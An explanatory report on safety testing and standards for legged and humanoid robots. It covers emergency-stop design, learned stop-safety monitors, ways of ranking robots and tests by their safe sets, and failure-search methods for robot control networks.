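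Agreement between testers also doesn't show that they are measuring the right thing. Testers who all bisect between 0 and 48 newtons on the imaginary robot will agree on the limit and miss the gap.

### Where the standards stand

ASTM International, an American standards organisation, began work on a disturbance test for legged robots on 22 June 2023. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) lists the proposal as WK86916, with Weng as the technical contact, and gives the lack of any standard in the area as the reason for it. Weng described the goal as measuring "walking without falling-over" so that robots are safe enough to interact with people (ASTM, 2023), though staying upright is only part of that safety.

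The proposal has not become a standard. ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists no active standards and one proposal, WK86916. Norton, who chairs the ASTM committee responsible for robotics, presented the impactor experiment alongside the proposal in October 2025, after a slide on "The Kick Test" and "The Hockey Stick Test".

Other organisations have moved faster on general performance tests. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a set of basic walking and handling tasks in its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*. It plans to give the test equipment free to participating American manufacturers and to established test centres. The published outline doesn't mention pushes or impacts. NIST has separately given Weng a grant to develop standardised stability tests for legged robots, according to Iowa State University's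 *The value of physical intelligence*.

In the summer of 2026, ISO published ISO 18646-5, the first international standard for measuring how well legged robots move. In *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (经济日报 [Economic Daily], 2026), Qiao Bo, the convenor of ISO's study group on legged robots, says that companies used to run their own tests and that their data didn't match. The World Humanoid Robot Games have already used the standard's methods for scoring, and a Chinese certification scheme has adopted some of its measures.

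However, a good result under the new standard is not evidence that a robot is safe. ISO (2026) states in the scope that the document "is not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements". ISO is drafting separate safety requirements, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance, and lists them as a committee draft under review.

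## The emergency stop on a humanoid

A command to stop can make a walking robot fall over, just as a push can. This is a serious problem for factories, where almost every machine has an emergency stop button.

### Why most machines stop by losing power

The standards for industrial machines are based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe. When someone presses the red button on a conveyor, switches cut the current, and the belt stops and stays stopped without any software. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Siemens, August 2026) calls such machines *fail-passive*.

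EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0:** the power goes off immediately.
- **Category 1:** the power stays on while the machine comes to a controlled stop and then goes off.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on.

An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, so the machine always ends up without power.

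A walking humanoid needs its leg motors to hold it up. If the power goes off mid-stride, its joints give way and it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A Category 1 stop only delays the fall, unless the robot first gets into a posture it can hold without power.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company connected early models of Digit to an external safety controller, but the robot fell if communication failed. The company then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a Category 1 stop. It still considered this insufficient to protect people nearby, so it kept its robots behind barriers.

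Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. It can avoid people, stop or sit down, depending on what kind of human presence it detects (Tangermann 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Once seated, the robot is fail-passive again if it can stay seated without power, but it first has to sit down without falling.

### A certified chain that ends at the robot

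The Siemens team set up a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it carried a small cube between two points along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the area, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When a person breaks the curtain or presses the emergency stop, the following happens:

1. An input module passes the signal to a safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults.
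2. The safety controller sends a stop command by wireless network. It uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers and checks every message. If valid messages stop arriving, the robot has to stop anyway.
3. A program on the robot's own computer receives the command and tells the walking software to halt.
4. The robot comes to a standstill and keeps balancing until an operator allows it to continue.

Engineers rate such a chain by how often it would fail dangerously. The team cites a Siemens example for an ordinary machine, in which detecting the emergency contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, deciding what to do 5.0, and cutting the power 1.45. The total is about one dangerous failure per 136 million hours, which meets the highest performance level, PL e.

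In an ordinary machine, two monitored switches called contactors cut the power. The G1 instead relies on the wireless link and its balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously. The program that receives the stop command also runs on a computer without a safety rating. A conventional assessment can therefore cover everything up to the point where the command leaves the safety controller, but not the robot's response.

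The team doesn't claim that the whole system meets PL e, and it gives no failure rate for the robot. It also hasn't yet calculated a rate for the certified components in this cell; the figures above come from the example. The G1 has a laser sensor that makes it stop for obstacles, but the team leaves this out of the safety argument because nobody has rated the sensor's reliability.

The team tentatively compares the G1's stop to Category 1 but says the classification depends on whether and when the power goes off. The power stays on while the robot stands balancing. That fits Category 2 better, and EN 60204-1 doesn't accept Category 2 for an emergency stop.

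### How long the G1 takes to stop

The team measured some of the delays in the chain and took the others from data sheets and settings.

| Step | Time (ms) | Conventional assessment possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 | Yes |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 | Yes |
| Wireless command arrives | 30–39, with a cut-off at 192 | Yes |
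| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 | No |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 | No |

The team gives the worst case as about 1.1 seconds, including the slowest normal wireless delay of 39 milliseconds. But the system tolerates delays of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, which raises the total to 1.27 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a person covers 1.79 metres in the shorter time and 2.04 metres in the longer one. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the work area, and the installer still has to add an allowance for reaching through the curtain and for the robot walking towards the person.

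The robot's own response takes up about 90 percent of the 1.1 seconds and depends on where the robot is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. Braking harder doesn't always help, because an abrupt halt can make the robot fall.

The team also interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, and tried each three times. The robot came to a stable standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The slowest stop took longer than the supposed worst case, even though it didn't involve the light curtain. After 12 trials without a fall, the true fall rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The team planned 20 to 30 trials for each of eight scenarios, including someone entering while the robot walks, but left the other reliability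 results to a later study.

### Safe means able to stop

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, defines safety by what happens if the stop begins now. A fixed program, the *fallback controller*, takes over and tries to bring the robot to a stable standing posture. For a robot in state x, the probability of success is

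V(x) = Pr[for some T ≤ T_max, x_T is in E, and x_t is in G for every t from 0 to T | x_0 = x].

E is the set of acceptable final postures, and T_max is the time allowed for the stop. G is the set of states without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint bent past its limit. A state x is *safely stoppable* if V(x) ≥ α, where α is a probability threshold that someone has to choose. If a stop from a given state succeeds 97 percent of the time, that state is safely stoppable for α = 0.95 but not for α = 0.99.

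This is a *reach-avoid* definition, because the robot has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. It can classify a robot differently from forward invariance, which requires that the robot never leave the safe set under its normal controller. The simulated robot Rabbit could speed up to 1.5 m/s but fell easily when it had to stop abruptly. If it can keep walking at that speed forever, it is safe under the invariance definition but not under this one. A robot walking towards a staircase that it hasn't noticed will fall if it carries on, so it is unsafe under the invariance definition, but it can still stop safely until shortly before the first step.

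The reach-avoid definition covers only the time until the robot reaches the final posture. A cart that has stopped in front of a wall stays there, but a standing humanoid has to keep balancing, and a software fault could still make it fall. A complete guarantee also needs a set of standing states that the robot won't leave.

### A different stopping controller, a different safe set

Which states a humanoid can safely stop from depends on its fallback controller, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the humanoid is moving forward at speed v, with its centre of mass at height h = 0.7 metres, directly above its ankle. If we treat it as an upside-down pendulum of constant height, it can come to rest only by pressing on the floor at the *capture point*, which is v·√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Here that is 0.27 metres ahead for every metre per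 second of speed.

If the toes reach 0.1 metres ahead of the ankle, a controller that keeps the feet in place can stop the robot only from speeds up to 0.37 m/s. Another controller might step half a metre forward in 0.3 seconds. The distance from the toes to the capture point roughly triples during the step, but the new foot can still reach it if the robot started at up to almost 1 m/s. A robot moving at 0.6 m/s is therefore safe only with the second controller.

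But the second controller needs clear floor in front of the robot. If it always steps forward and a box is in the way, the robot may hit the box even at 0.3 m/s. The first controller could have stopped the robot on the spot from that speed, so in this case neither controller's safe set contains the other's.

The fallback controller in the Carnegie Mellon and Siemens study has a similar weakness. It moves a G1 towards an upright posture without accounting for its surroundings. In the study's task, the robot picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it elsewhere and puts it down. When a stop failed in simulation, the legs had typically stayed in place while the upper body hit something. If the controller withdrew the arms first, many of the states from which stops failed might become safe, without any change to how the robot does its task.

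### Training a network to predict failed stops

The humanoid's state has too many variables for an exact calculation of V, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate it. They call their method PRISM, for Proactive Refinement of Importance-sampled Stoppability Monitors. In simulation it works as follows:

1. The robot performs the task three times. From a selection of moments in each run, the simulator starts the fallback controller and records whether the stop succeeds.
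2. The network learns to predict these outcomes from the robot's state.
3. The program tests the network on a separate, fixed set of states and finds the ones it predicts worst.
4. The robot performs the task three more times. The program takes many samples where the robot passes through the poorly predicted region and few elsewhere.
5. The simulator tries a stop from each new sample, the network trains on all the data so far, and the process returns to step 3.

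The extra sampling helps because the network learns little from most states. Almost any stop succeeds during ordinary walking, and the dangerous states cluster around the moments when the robot picks up or puts down the object. A tester who pressed the button only while the robot was walking would probably never see those failures. About 28 percent of the stops failed when the researchers sampled the simulated task at even intervals.

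The researchers say that training on single successes and failures makes the network's output converge to the true probability V. This is correct for the ordinary training formula, but theirs weights successes and failures differently to compensate for their imbalance. If each failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success, a state from which 90 percent of stops succeed gets a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 2.5 × 0.1), or 78 percent. The score can still rank states by danger, but it isn't a probability unless corrected for the weights.

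### Unsafe states that the network called safe

The table shows the network's errors on new data. "Even sampling" means that the researchers took samples at regular intervals instead of using PRISM.

| Robot data | Method | Task runs | Training states | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | PRISM, first round | 3 | 715 | 30.0% | 6.2% |
| Simulated | PRISM, final round | 54 | 7,339 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
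| Simulated | Even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Simulated | Even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Real | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 5.9% | 30.0% |
| Real | Even sampling | 20 | 4,169 | 11.3% | 17.8% |
| Real | Even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 6.7% | 22.7% |

In simulation, PRISM used about 40 percent fewer training states than even sampling over the same 54 runs and performed almost as well. It did much better than even sampling with a similar number of states, but the even samples came from only 30 runs. Some of PRISM's advantage may come from training on more runs. A comparison with about 7,300 evenly spaced samples from all 54 runs would have shown whether it does.

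For the real-robot results, the researchers recorded the states of a physical G1 during the task, then replayed them in the simulator and tried the stops there. The table therefore shows how well the network predicts simulated stops from states that a real robot reached. Simulating the stops is a sensible way to avoid breaking robots, but it doesn't show how often the physical G1 would have fallen or hit something.

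The test used five new runs. If about 35 percent of their states were unsafe, as in the training data, PRISM would have classified just over half of all states as unsafe. About 4 percent of the states it classified as safe would have been unsafe.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a separate simulation, the strictest threshold, 0.47, missed 0.6 percent of the unsafe states but raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the safe ones. The most lenient, 0.57, missed 18.5 percent and raised false alarms in 1.1 percent, so a small change in the threshold greatly changed both error rates. The definition of α implies that a higher threshold should be stricter, not more lenient, so the network apparently scored danger rather than safety in this test.

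In simulation, a floor with more grip raised the share of unsafe states from 30.5 to 36.8 percent, and the share of those states that the network missed rose from 11.2 to 25.3 percent. The researchers explain that the feet can no longer slip slightly during a hard stop, so the robot's momentum tips it over the edge of its feet. Laying a non-slip floor to make a factory safer could therefore make both the stop and the warning system worse.

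The researchers also want the network to start a stop by itself when the score V falls below the threshold. That may be too late, because a stop that starts at a low V will probably fail. The network would have to react while V was still high, but V may drop suddenly when an arm reaches over a conveyor. A robot that avoided every unsafe state might also never be able to pick up the object. The researchers suggest adding a recovery controller that first moves the robot back to a state from which it can stop.

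### Can a learned estimate replace a failure rate?

Safety integrity level (SIL) 2, an industrial reliability grade, allows a safety function to fail in up to 1 in 100 uses only if it has to act no more than once a year. A function that has to act more often must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The researchers say that detecting more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, but that is wrong for a robot that needs the warning often. If a robot entered an unsafe state once a minute and the network missed 0.6 percent of those states, it would miss one about every three hours.

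Three of the researchers, Ding, Cui and Wang, also wrote the Siemens study, which concludes more cautiously that such a network could reduce the remaining risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for contactors from data on the parts. Manufacturers know how many switching operations it takes for a tenth of the contactors to fail, and what fraction of the failures are dangerous. With two contactors in series, the power stays on only if both fail, and monitoring can detect the first failure before the second occurs. The result still depends on the method: for the same pair of contactors, Siemens gets 1.45 failures per billion hours under one standard and 7.3 under another. But both figures are tiny, and engineers agree on how to do the calculation.

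This approach doesn't work for the network, whose errors come from training, not wear. Adding a second copy wouldn't help, because it would misjudge the same states as the first. The error rate also changes with the task and the floor.

Operating experience can't easily fill the gap either. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company would need about 3 million hours of operation without one. Agility's robots had logged just over 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), and the earlier models spent that time behind barriers.

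But the contactors' failure rate measures only how reliably they cut the power. Cutting the power makes a walking humanoid fall, so even a perfect contactor wouldn't make the stop safe. The network estimates the right thing, but it is still wrong much too often. For now it makes sense as an additional warning, alongside certified equipment that detects people and barriers or distance that keep them clear of a falling robot. The Siemens team also recommends limiting the walking speed to one the robot can recover from.

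### A standard for robots that need power to stay up

ISO is drafting a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. The original proposal, BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, explains why the existing standards weren't enough. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

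In mid-2026, the standard was still a committee draft, which ISO's technical committee reviews before a wider vote. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Participants want the standard to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. A parallel project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The EU's new machinery regulation will replace the current directive in early 2027, well before the standard is due.

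ISO's draft *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These robots may have two legs, four legs or wheels. The draft covers their intended use and foreseeable misuse in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

A humanoid in a warehouse is therefore within the scope of ISO 25785-1, but one that serves customers in a shop isn't. The revised ISO 13482 covers commercial and personal service robots, and ISO's *Safety requirements for service robots* lists it as a final draft awaiting approval. ISO 25785-1 also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person entirely controls, even though a remotely operated humanoid falls just as hard when it loses power.

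The draft is only Part 1, which covers the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on installing such robots for particular applications. The failed stops in the Carnegie Mellon and Siemens study show why both parts are necessary, because a G1 that stops safely in an empty room may hit a conveyor when it stops beside one.

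## Which robot is safer, and which test is harder

A company choosing between two humanoids may have a map of each one's safe set and still not know which is safer. Tests are also hard to rank, because the test that makes a robot fail most often can miss failures that a gentler-looking test finds. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-Based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a strict rule for ranking tests that also works for robots.

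### Safer in every situation

Under this rule, one robot is safer than another only if every state that is safe for the second is also safe for the first, and the first has at least one more safe state. Mathematicians call this *ordering by inclusion*. The tester has to map both robots over the same operational state space, with the same failure set and testing policy. On slopes, the Digit-HZDRL controller met this condition when compared with Digit-HZD.

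Suppose robot A is safe when it walks steadily or starts abruptly, and robot B is safe when it walks steadily or stops abruptly. Neither safe set contains the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. A third robot that is safe in all three cases would rank above both.

Many pairs of robots are like A and B. Suppose a map has 64 starting points, of which two are unsafe for one robot and six for another. The first robot ranks higher only if both of its unsafe points are among the other's six. If unsafe points were scattered at random, the chance of that would be 15 in 2,016, or less than 1 percent. Real robots tend to have trouble in the same difficult conditions, which makes a ranking more likely, but the two still can't be ranked if even one of the first robot's unsafe points is safe for the second.

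If one robot's safe set contains another's, the first robot is safe at least as much of the time, however its owner uses it. If the first set doesn't contain the second, the second robot does better under some pattern of use, such as one consisting mostly of a situation only that robot can handle. The strict rule of inclusion therefore gives exactly the rankings that hold for every owner.

### Four ways to rank robots A and B

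A customer who knows how the robot will be used can rank more pairs of robots. Suppose 60 percent of a warehouse robot's movements are steady walking, 30 percent are abrupt starts and 10 percent are abrupt stops. Robot A's safe set covers 90 percent of this use and robot B's covers 70 percent. In a shop, where people often step in front of the robot, 10 percent of the movements might be abrupt starts and 30 percent abrupt stops. A's safe set would then cover 70 percent of the use and B's 90 percent, so each manufacturer could truthfully claim to make the safer robot for one of these customers.

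Ranking by size counts the situations in which each robot is safe, regardless of how the robot will be used. A and B tie at two out of three, much as Cassie-HZD and Digit-HZD had safe sets of nearly equal size but opposite strengths. The result also depends on how the tester divides up the situations. If the tester lists stops on dry and wet floors separately, and B is safe in both, B ranks higher, with three out of four to A's two.

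A worst-case ranking compares robots by how each performs in the situation it handles worst. Suppose A falls in 20 percent of its abrupt stops, B falls in 40 percent of its abrupt starts, and neither falls otherwise. A ranks first. But in the shop, A would fall in 6 percent of its movements and B in only 4 percent, because abrupt starts are less common there than abrupt stops.

| Ranking method | Result | What it discards |
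|---|---|---|
| Size of the safe set | Tie | Which situations are safe and how often they occur |
| Coverage weighted by use | A in the warehouse, B in the shop | Where the failures are, and every other pattern of use |
| Worst case | A | Every situation but the worst, and how rare that one is |
| Inclusion | No ranking | How often each situation occurs and how large the differences are |

None of these methods takes account of how much harm a fall does, although the standards count severity as part of risk.

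Weighted coverage is the most helpful of the four for a buyer who knows how the robot will be used. A regulator who approves a robot for general sale doesn't know this. The regulator would do better to publish a separate result for each situation, so that buyers can apply their own weights.

### When one test is harsher than another

Weng and colleagues also rank tests by comparing safe sets. They call one testing policy more *aggressive* than another if the robot's safe set under the first lies inside its safe set under the second. A robot that is safe from a given state under the more aggressive test is then also safe from that state under the milder one, so a laboratory can skip the milder test. The ranking holds only for the robot or group of robots whose safe sets the laboratory has mapped.

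Testers more often judge a test's harshness by the size of the forces or by how many failures it produces. Two sets of simulated experiments by Weng and colleagues show that neither measure is reliable.

The first set used Cassie with two controllers: RPPO, from the earlier maps, and HZDES, which combines hybrid zero dynamics with an evolutionary search for good settings. The robot started at a speed between −0.2 and 0.8 m/s, either speeding up, slowing down or holding steady, and had to walk at 0.4 m/s. Over ten seconds, the simulator repeatedly pushed its torso for one second and released it for the next. The pushes went up to 40 newtons forwards or backwards and 20 newtons sideways. Only a fall counted as failure.

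In one case, when RPPO was slowing down at 0.2 m/s and was pushed purely sideways, the map shows the robot as safe at 20 newtons but falling at 10. As with the blows to Digit, surviving the stronger force didn't guarantee surviving the weaker one. But the algorithm can remove a state from the map after a single fall, so the robot's fall rates at the two forces may be closer than the map suggests.

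Weng and colleagues then compared two sets of pushes, each concentrated in a different region of forces, so that neither was simply stronger. The robot used one of its two controllers at random in each run. Over 1,000 runs, it failed in 17 percent with the first set and 10 percent with the second. The first set of pushes was also at least as harsh as the second when compared by safe sets, so here the failure rate ranked them correctly.

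### Five ways to drive in front of a car

The failure rate worked less well as a measure in the second set of experiments, which tested two driving programs on a simulated three-lane road. One program stays in its lane and avoids collisions only by braking, while the other can also change lanes. The tester controls a vehicle in front, which starts up to 50 metres ahead in the same or a neighbouring lane. Both vehicles start at speeds of up to 25 m/s, and only a collision with the vehicle in front counts as a failure.

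The front vehicle followed one of five policies:

- **Steady:** it keeps its lane and speed.
- **Braking:** it keeps its lane and brakes to a stop.
- **Cut-in:** if it starts in another lane, it waits for a dangerous moment, changes into the car's lane and brakes to a stop. If it starts in the same lane, it just brakes.
- **Predictive:** it predicts where the car will go and tries to get close to it, changing lanes repeatedly if necessary.
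- **Learned:** a neural network drives it, trained to cause rear-end collisions.

The table gives the failure rates over 1,000 runs from randomly chosen starting states.

| Testing policy | Car that can change lanes | Car that stays in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Braking | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Cut-in | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Predictive | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Learned | 40.7% | 41.0% |

By these rates, the learned policy is by far the harshest test, but the safe sets support only part of that ranking. For the car that can change lanes, braking is harsher than steady driving, and each of the last three policies is harsher than braking. Those three can't be ranked against one another, because each causes crashes from some states that the others leave safe. For the car that stays in its lane, braking and the learned policy can't be ranked either, though only because of 0.2 percent of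 the states.

In one run, the car was driving at 5 m/s and the front vehicle was 10 metres ahead in the next lane, driving at 20 m/s. The learned policy cut in and braked too early, so the car stopped in time. The cut-in policy stayed in the next lane longer, then moved over at the right moment to cause a collision.

Under the cut-in policy, about 16.4 percent of all states fell outside the safe set of the car that can change lanes. States that counted as safe under the learned policy made up 7 of those 16.4 percentage points. A laboratory that tested only with the learned policy, because of its high failure rate, would therefore miss about 43 percent of the unsafe states found with the cut-in policy.

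The failure rate is misleading here because it measures little more than the size of the unsafe set. The tester drew starting states evenly, so the rate is close to the share of states outside the safe set. For the learned policy and the lane-changing car, the rate and the share are both about 41 percent. The rate doesn't show whether the unsafe states include the ones another test would find.

Weng and colleagues reverse the inclusion signs for these policies, but their table of differences between the sets makes the order clear. Their maps have a coarse resolution of 5 metres and 5 m/s, so some of the inclusions they found might not hold on a finer map.

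### Comparing two tests without mapping both

Mapping the safe set for every test takes many runs, so Weng and colleagues propose a check that needs fewer. The tester maps the safe set for the presumably harsher test, then runs the other test from random points in that map. If the robot fails, the presumed ranking is wrong. If it survives enough runs and hardly ever leaves the map, the tester accepts the ranking.

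A failure limit of 1 percent and a confidence of 99.99 percent require 917 runs, by the same formula that gave 342 for the walking robots. With Cassie, a second full map would have taken 3,061 runs. In the driving tests, the tester tried all 20 ordered pairs of policies, using either driving program at random. Ten comparisons passed after 917 runs, six ended in a collision, and four needed a second map, which took 2,398 runs on average.

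As with the walking robots, a robot can still pass if it fails in up to 1 percent of runs, so the first test might miss some failures that the second one finds.

### Does it help to try the dangerous tests first?

The tests so far differed in what they could do to the robot. Testers can also use the same starting states and pushes but try them in a different order, or try some more often. Given enough time, all such methods try the same cases, so the only possible advantage is speed. Many researchers try to gain speed by testing the most dangerous cases first.

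Weng and colleagues present an impossibility theorem against this. It holds that, averaged over all possible robots, no order finds failures sooner than any other. In symbols, for any two orders T₁ and T₂,

Σ P(g | f, m, T₁) = Σ P(g | f, m, T₂),

where both sums run over every possible robot f, m is the number of runs, and g is any sequence of results, such as "pass, pass, fail". The theorem adapts the *No Free Lunch* theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for computer programs that search for the best solution to a problem.

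A small example shows why this should be true. Suppose a robot either passes or fails each of three tests. There are then eight possible kinds of robot, one for each combination of results.

1. Whichever test comes first, four of the eight robots fail it.
2. If the robot passes, four possible robots remain. Two of them fail the second test, whichever of the remaining two tests the tester picks.
3. If it passes again, two possible robots remain, and one of them fails the last test.

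So in any order, the first test exposes four robots, the second exposes two and the third exposes one, and one robot never fails. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because those results give no information about the remaining tests. The general proof repeats this step for any number of tests. Each new run is equally likely to produce any of its possible outcomes, so it multiplies the probability by the same factor whichever run the tester chooses. Adding up the probabilities of the outcomes that count as failures then gives the result for failures.

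### A mistake in the proof

The three tests in the example are independent, but the runs that Weng and colleagues study are not. Each run lasts many steps, and two runs may begin in the same way. Their proof still treats the results of whole runs as independent.

Suppose each run consists of two pushes, each from the left or the right, and the robot always reacts to the same sequence in the same way. Among all possible robots, half of those still standing fall at each new push. A tester who tries left-left and then left-right tests only three different pushes, because both runs begin with the same one. One robot in eight survives all three, so this tester finds a failure in 88 percent of all possible robots. A tester who tries left-left and then right-left tests four pushes and finds a failure in 94 percent, because only one robot in 16 survives all four.

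So order does matter, even on average over all possible robots, and a tester should vary how the runs begin. The theorem is correct if each run is a single step, or if "all possible robots" means every possible way of assigning results to whole runs. But a robot's motion unfolds step by step, so the second reading includes robots whose results are inconsistent, such as one that falls at the first push from the left in one run and survives the identical push in the next.

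### Real robots are not drawn evenly

A larger problem is that even the corrected theorem gives every possible robot the same weight. Weng and colleagues justify this by treating the robot as a *black box*, a system whose inner workings the tester doesn't know, which they take to mean that "a robot can do anything". But a tester can know a good deal about robots in general without knowing how this one works. If all possible robots were equally likely, a robot that stayed up under pushes of 10, 11 and 13 newtons would be no more likely to stay up at 12 than one that had fallen at all three.

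Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the original theorem, in which all search methods tie if and only if the class of problems is *closed under permutation* and every problem in it is equally likely. For robots, closure means that if the class includes some robot, it also includes every robot with the same results shuffled among the tests. If one robot falls only at pushes above 30 newtons, there must be an equally likely robot that falls at the same number of forces scattered from 1 to 40 newtons.

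Few classes meet this condition. With three pass-or-fail tests, the eight possible robots form 255 different classes, of which 15 are closed under permutation. With ten tests, 2,047 of about 10³⁰⁸ classes are closed. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* gives reasons why classes of practical problems are unlikely to be closed, which the counts alone don't show. For robots, the main reason is that real robots usually react similarly to similar pushes, and shuffling the results destroys any connection between similar tests. Even Cassie-RPPO's unexpected falls in the rhythm test occurred in one continuous band of frequencies.

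Weng and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the theorem is not valid for their own driving tests, because a car can't accelerate by an arbitrary amount or jump sideways, and normally stays where it is after braking to a stop. But they argue that the theorem may still apply to part of a robot's operational state space, and that more complex robots come closer to meeting its conditions. They also say that successful examples of accelerated testing don't refute it, because the systems tested weren't true black boxes.

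The second half of that defence is doubtful. A complex robot is harder to predict from its design, but that doesn't mean its failures are evenly scattered. A tester can measure whether they are.

The theorem is more useful as a reminder that any faster order of testing relies on an assumption about the robots. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, likewise argues that the original theorems matter for what they show about problems that are not equally likely. For example, of the two Cassie controllers, RPPO fell most easily when pushed diagonally from behind, and HZDES when pushed diagonally from the front. A tester who began with pushes from behind would find RPPO's failures quickly but might run out of time before finding those of HZDES.

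A standard that uses a fixed order and a limited number of runs can favour one manufacturer. Capito and colleagues require a standard test to work reliably on robots from different makers, and describe this as an unsolved problem, particularly for accelerated methods.

### What knowledge about failures gains

Recent experiments measure how much a tester gains by learning from earlier failures. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested four neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In each simulated test, the arm had to pick up one of seven objects, such as a sponge or a carrot, from a random position on a table. Each testing method had 200 tests per run and ten runs per network.

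One method chose scenes at random, and another chose scenes as different as possible from those already tested. The guided methods also trained a small program on the results so far to predict which scenes would lead to failure, and used its predictions to choose the next scene. The table shows the percentage of tests that ended in failure and includes the best guided method for each network.

| Network | Random | Spread out | Guided |
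|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

With GR00T-N1.6, guidance raised the number of failures found in 200 tests from about 71 to about 131. If the theorem's assumption held for this network, the results of past scenes would not help predict new ones, and all three methods would do equally well. The failures of these systems evidently cluster in ways a simple program can learn, even though complex, learned systems ought to resemble a black box. Spreading the tests out without such a program found almost no additional failures. With OpenVLA, no method could find many more failures, because nearly every scene made it fail.

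The tester's knowledge can also come from a substitute that is easier to test than the real system, such as a simulator. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the substitute's failures as hints about where the real system might fail, then correct them with a limited number of tests on the real system. On a set of driving scenarios, 32 percent of their tests found a failure, compared with 23 percent of random tests.

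How much the substitute helps depends on how well it matches the real target. In the driving scenarios, its results had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the target's predicted failures, and it contributed little. In a test of how well a car's cameras detect other vehicles, the correlation was about 0.5, and 24 percent of the tests found a failure with the substitute's help, compared with 14 to 17 percent without it. Weng and colleagues similarly concede in their 2025 work on repeatable measures that the gain from adaptive testing depends on whether a problem can be accelerated at all.

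A test method can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. In the same camera test, Parashar and colleagues tried a simpler version of their method that didn't try to spread the tests out. It found failures in 32 percent of tests, compared with 24 percent for the full method, but its score for how widely the scenarios varied was 0.48 instead of 0.78. Its failure rate was higher because it kept returning to similar failures, which would be of little use to an engineer who already knew about them.

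*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between searching for any failure, searching for the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Guided search is good at finding some failure, but its failure rates don't show which robot is safer. In random tests, EO-1 failed slightly more often than GR00T-N1.6, though the difference could be due to chance. In guided tests, GR00T-N1.6's failure rate was 5 percentage points higher than EO-1's. The search gave each network different scenes, so this may only mean that GR00T-N1.6's failures were easier to predict. A fair comparison would require running both on the same scenes, including those the search found for either one.

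## A household robot that follows spoken instructions

For most of the machines discussed so far, engineers could describe failure in advance as a collision, a fall or too much force. A household robot that takes spoken instructions can cause harm without any of these. It might hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it, or leave a blanket on a space heater. Both examples come from *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots that can attempt almost any chore.

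### Unsafe states that nobody can list

Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as staying out of an unsafe set of physical states. Semantic safety means respecting common-sense constraints that depend on what objects are and what people do with them.

The robot's position, speed and grip force may be the same whether it hands the blueberry to an adult or to a baby. An engineer could add the person's age and whether the blueberry is whole to the state. But the state would also need everyone's allergies, in case the robot serves peanuts, and the temperature of every appliance, in case it puts a blanket on one. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints, and extremely difficult to define a state space that includes them.

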